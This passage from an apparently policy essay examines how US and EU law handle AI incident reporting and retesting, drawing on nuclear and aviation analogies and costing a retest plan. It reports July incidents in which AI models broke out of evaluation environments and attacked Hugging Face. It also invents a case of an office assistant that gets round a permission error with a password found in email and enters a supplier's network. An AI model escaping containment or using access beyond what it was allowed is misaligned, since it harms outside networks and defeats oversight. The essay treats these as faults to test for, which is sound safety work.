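California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for a large developer as $1 million per violation.

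*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The NRC would have learned little about valves from a similar rule, because nobody was hurt at Browns Ferry.

SB 53 also leaves testing to the developers. Before a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish the results of its safety assessments. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its framework, so California can enforce a promise in the framework to retest a model after an incident. But the developer decides what to promise, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot choose a test or extend it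 to a competitor's model.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the July incidents with an executive order on September 18. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order asked experts to consider widening the definition of a critical incident to include attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and requiring companies to have independent verifiers in their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on November 18 the state published recommendations that included safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

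A related law, SB 813, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and creates a system of independent verification organizations to assess AI models, but a California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring might have detected the Hugging Face attack earlier, but the change would not require anyone to retest a model afterwards.

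Under New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but the Act's main provisions don't let the office order a particular test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely. An earlier version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

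### Voluntary testing in Washington

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents or to retest a model after one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order does not let the government approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

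The administration finished its framework for these tests by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nobody has to publish the results either, or disclose that a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government tested for any given fault, so a clean review of one model does not help in deciding whether to test another.

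On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to third-party audits and evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

A US House bill released in June would have gone further, requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year while freezing state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would have been the nearest thing in American law to a fixed test interval for AI, but they would not necessarily have included a test for the fault that had just caused an incident.

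A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. As introduced, the bill could prevent California from requiring the audits it is now considering. On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, outlined a new version that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting, and she may proceed without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

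The administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to declare in a policy statement that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force.

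Companies have a reasonable complaint about inconsistent state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in December that these rules burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The complaint is hardly an argument against retesting, because small businesses don't train models with 10^26 calculations, and all fifty states could accept the results of a single test.

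| Law or policy | What triggers a report | Who tests | Can the authority choose and repeat the test? | Must it weigh cost? | Can it reach other companies' models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | The provider; the Commission or its experts may also test | It can choose; it can probably repeat, with reasons for each request | Only whether the demand is proportionate | Yes, if they carry systemic risk |
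| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer | No | No power to order a test | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A safety incident | The developer | No | No power to order a test | No |
| US federal policy | Nothing | The developer; the government if the company agrees | Only by agreement | No power to order a test | Only by agreement |

### Borrowing from reactors and aircraft

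Several recent proposals would apply methods from older industries to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on the technique that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of core damage. In the AI version, assessors trace the ways a model could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and record their evidence and assumptions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how AI regulators could learn from near misses.

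Other proposals resemble older institutions, even if nobody copied them. California's proposal to put verifiers inside AI laboratories is much like the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at nuclear plants. A new group in the House of Representatives plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress, somewhat as the NTSB does for air crashes, but without the NTSB's investigators or legal powers. Lau and colleagues also describe a plan from a business leaders' group to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

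One objection to these analogies is that AI models change too fast, often several times a year. By the time a regulator finished a nuclear-style rulemaking, the model that caused the problem would have been replaced. This is a good reason not to write the details of a test into a regulation or rely on a fixed schedule, but it doesn't justify skipping retests, since each update could bring the fault back. A popular model may also encounter more situations in a day than all the valves in American nuclear plants do in a year, so its record can become informative very quickly if the company would notice the failures.

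Failure rates are also less stable for AI models than for valves, because a behavior such as sycophancy depends on how a request is phrased. Attackers make this worse by searching for wording that causes a failure. A single probability of failure for a model could therefore be quite misleading, and multiplying several such probabilities together, as a nuclear risk assessment does, would compound the error. Regulators can still compare models on the same set of situations. Nuclear estimates are not always reliable either, as TVA's first rating of the Browns Ferry failure showed.

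The hardest objection is that it is difficult to tell which models share the cause of a failure. An engineer can see from a drawing whether a valve has the kind of joint that failed, but nobody can yet reliably do the same with a model's weights. Two companies' models may share a fault without the companies knowing, because they learned from similar data or because one learned from the other's answers. Similar incidents may also have different causes. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment for its July breaches, while OpenAI's model escaped from its environment. A regulator who treated these as one failure mode might order a test that was right for only one of them.

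The case for exempting a model from a first test is weaker if nobody can say which designs are susceptible to the failure, because testing all of them once may be the only way to find out.

### An invented incident

Suppose that in 2027 a company sells an office assistant that runs on its model, A. While moving files for a customer, A gets a permission error, finds a password in an old email and uses it to enter a supplier's network. Nobody is hurt. The company recreates the situation 3,000 times with small variations, and A misuses a password in six of them (0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%). Twelve models on the European market, including A, can do this kind of work.

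Under current California law, the company might not have to report the incident, because nobody was injured. The AI Office could do more than federal officials, who could ask the other companies to test their models but could not require them to.

**Which models should the Office test?** The Office could begin by asking every provider for records of similar behaviour. This takes little effort, and before the MD-11 crash the FAA lacked reports that Boeing already had. But a provider that never looked may have no records, so the Office should also have all 12 models tested once. Testing only A and its close relatives could miss other affected models, just as that approach would have missed the worse of the two Olympus duodenoscope models.

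A test of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 0.1% of runs. If each run costs $5, the test costs $15,000 per model, or $180,000 for all 12. The test's danger is a bigger concern than its cost, since both July incidents happened during evaluations. If each model had a 1% chance of escaping the test environment and attacking a real network, the chance of at least one such attack across the 12 tests would be about 11%. The testers should therefore use imitation networks and passwords, and first check that the environment has no outside connection.

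**How often should the test be repeated?** Suppose model A fails, along with a smaller model from the same company and one competitor's model, while the other nine complete their 3,000 runs without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate for each of the nine could still be as high as 0.1%. If this situation came up 50,000 times a day for one of them, that could mean up to 50 break-ins a day, so one clean test is not enough to justify ending the checks. A week of real use without a break-in would be much stronger evidence, lowering the bound to less than one in 100,000. That bound holds only if the provider's monitoring would have caught every break-in.

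The provider should repeat the full test before each relevant update for the three models that failed. With 17 updates a year, this would cost $255,000 per model. The other nine could have a shorter test of 300 runs before each update, which would cost $25,500 per model a year and have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that had reached 1% of runs. The shorter test has only a 26% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 0.1% of runs, so these models should also have the full test every six months, for another $30,000 each. The total would be about $1.3 million a year, compared with $3.1 million for giving every model the full test at every update.

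The AI Office could hardly run all of these tests itself. Twelve models with 17 updates each would produce 204 sets of results a year for a unit of 36 people who have other work. The Office could have the providers run the tests, while its own staff read every result from the three models that failed and check a sample of the rest.

The law supports only part of this plan. Article 92 would allow the first test of all 12 models if they were in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could then use the results to seek binding commitments to keep testing the three that failed. It would have much less leverage over the other nine, because a passing result is unlikely to raise the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 requires. Unless the providers of those nine volunteered, repeated tests would depend on Article 55 and on how each provider interpreted the Code.

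A provider might seek an exemption by arguing that its model is not susceptible to the fault, as the owner of a sturdy nuclear valve might. The argument that a different company trained the model is weak as long as nobody knows what caused the fault. A clean test of the previous version is better evidence, but an update could introduce the fault.

The best argument for an exemption is that the product cannot do the harm because it has no access to passwords or to another company's network, like a valve without the weak joint. The Office should still have somebody check the real product, because Anthropic's test environments were also supposed to be isolated, and the threads at Browns Ferry were strong enough on the drawing. The exemption should cover the product, not the model, since another business could build something on the same model and give it every password in the company.

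The Code already lets a provider do less evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has fully assessed before, judged partly by both models' scores on simpler tests. This would be a mistake for a newly discovered fault, because the provider probably didn't test the older model for it. The older model would have to pass the new test before the provider could do less evaluation of the newer one.

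An exemption would also have to end whenever the provider gave the product new tools or connections, which may happen every few weeks for an office assistant. Proving each time that the product is still isolated could easily cost more than the $1,500 for a short test, so many AI providers, unlike the owners of nuclear valves, may find it cheaper to run the test.
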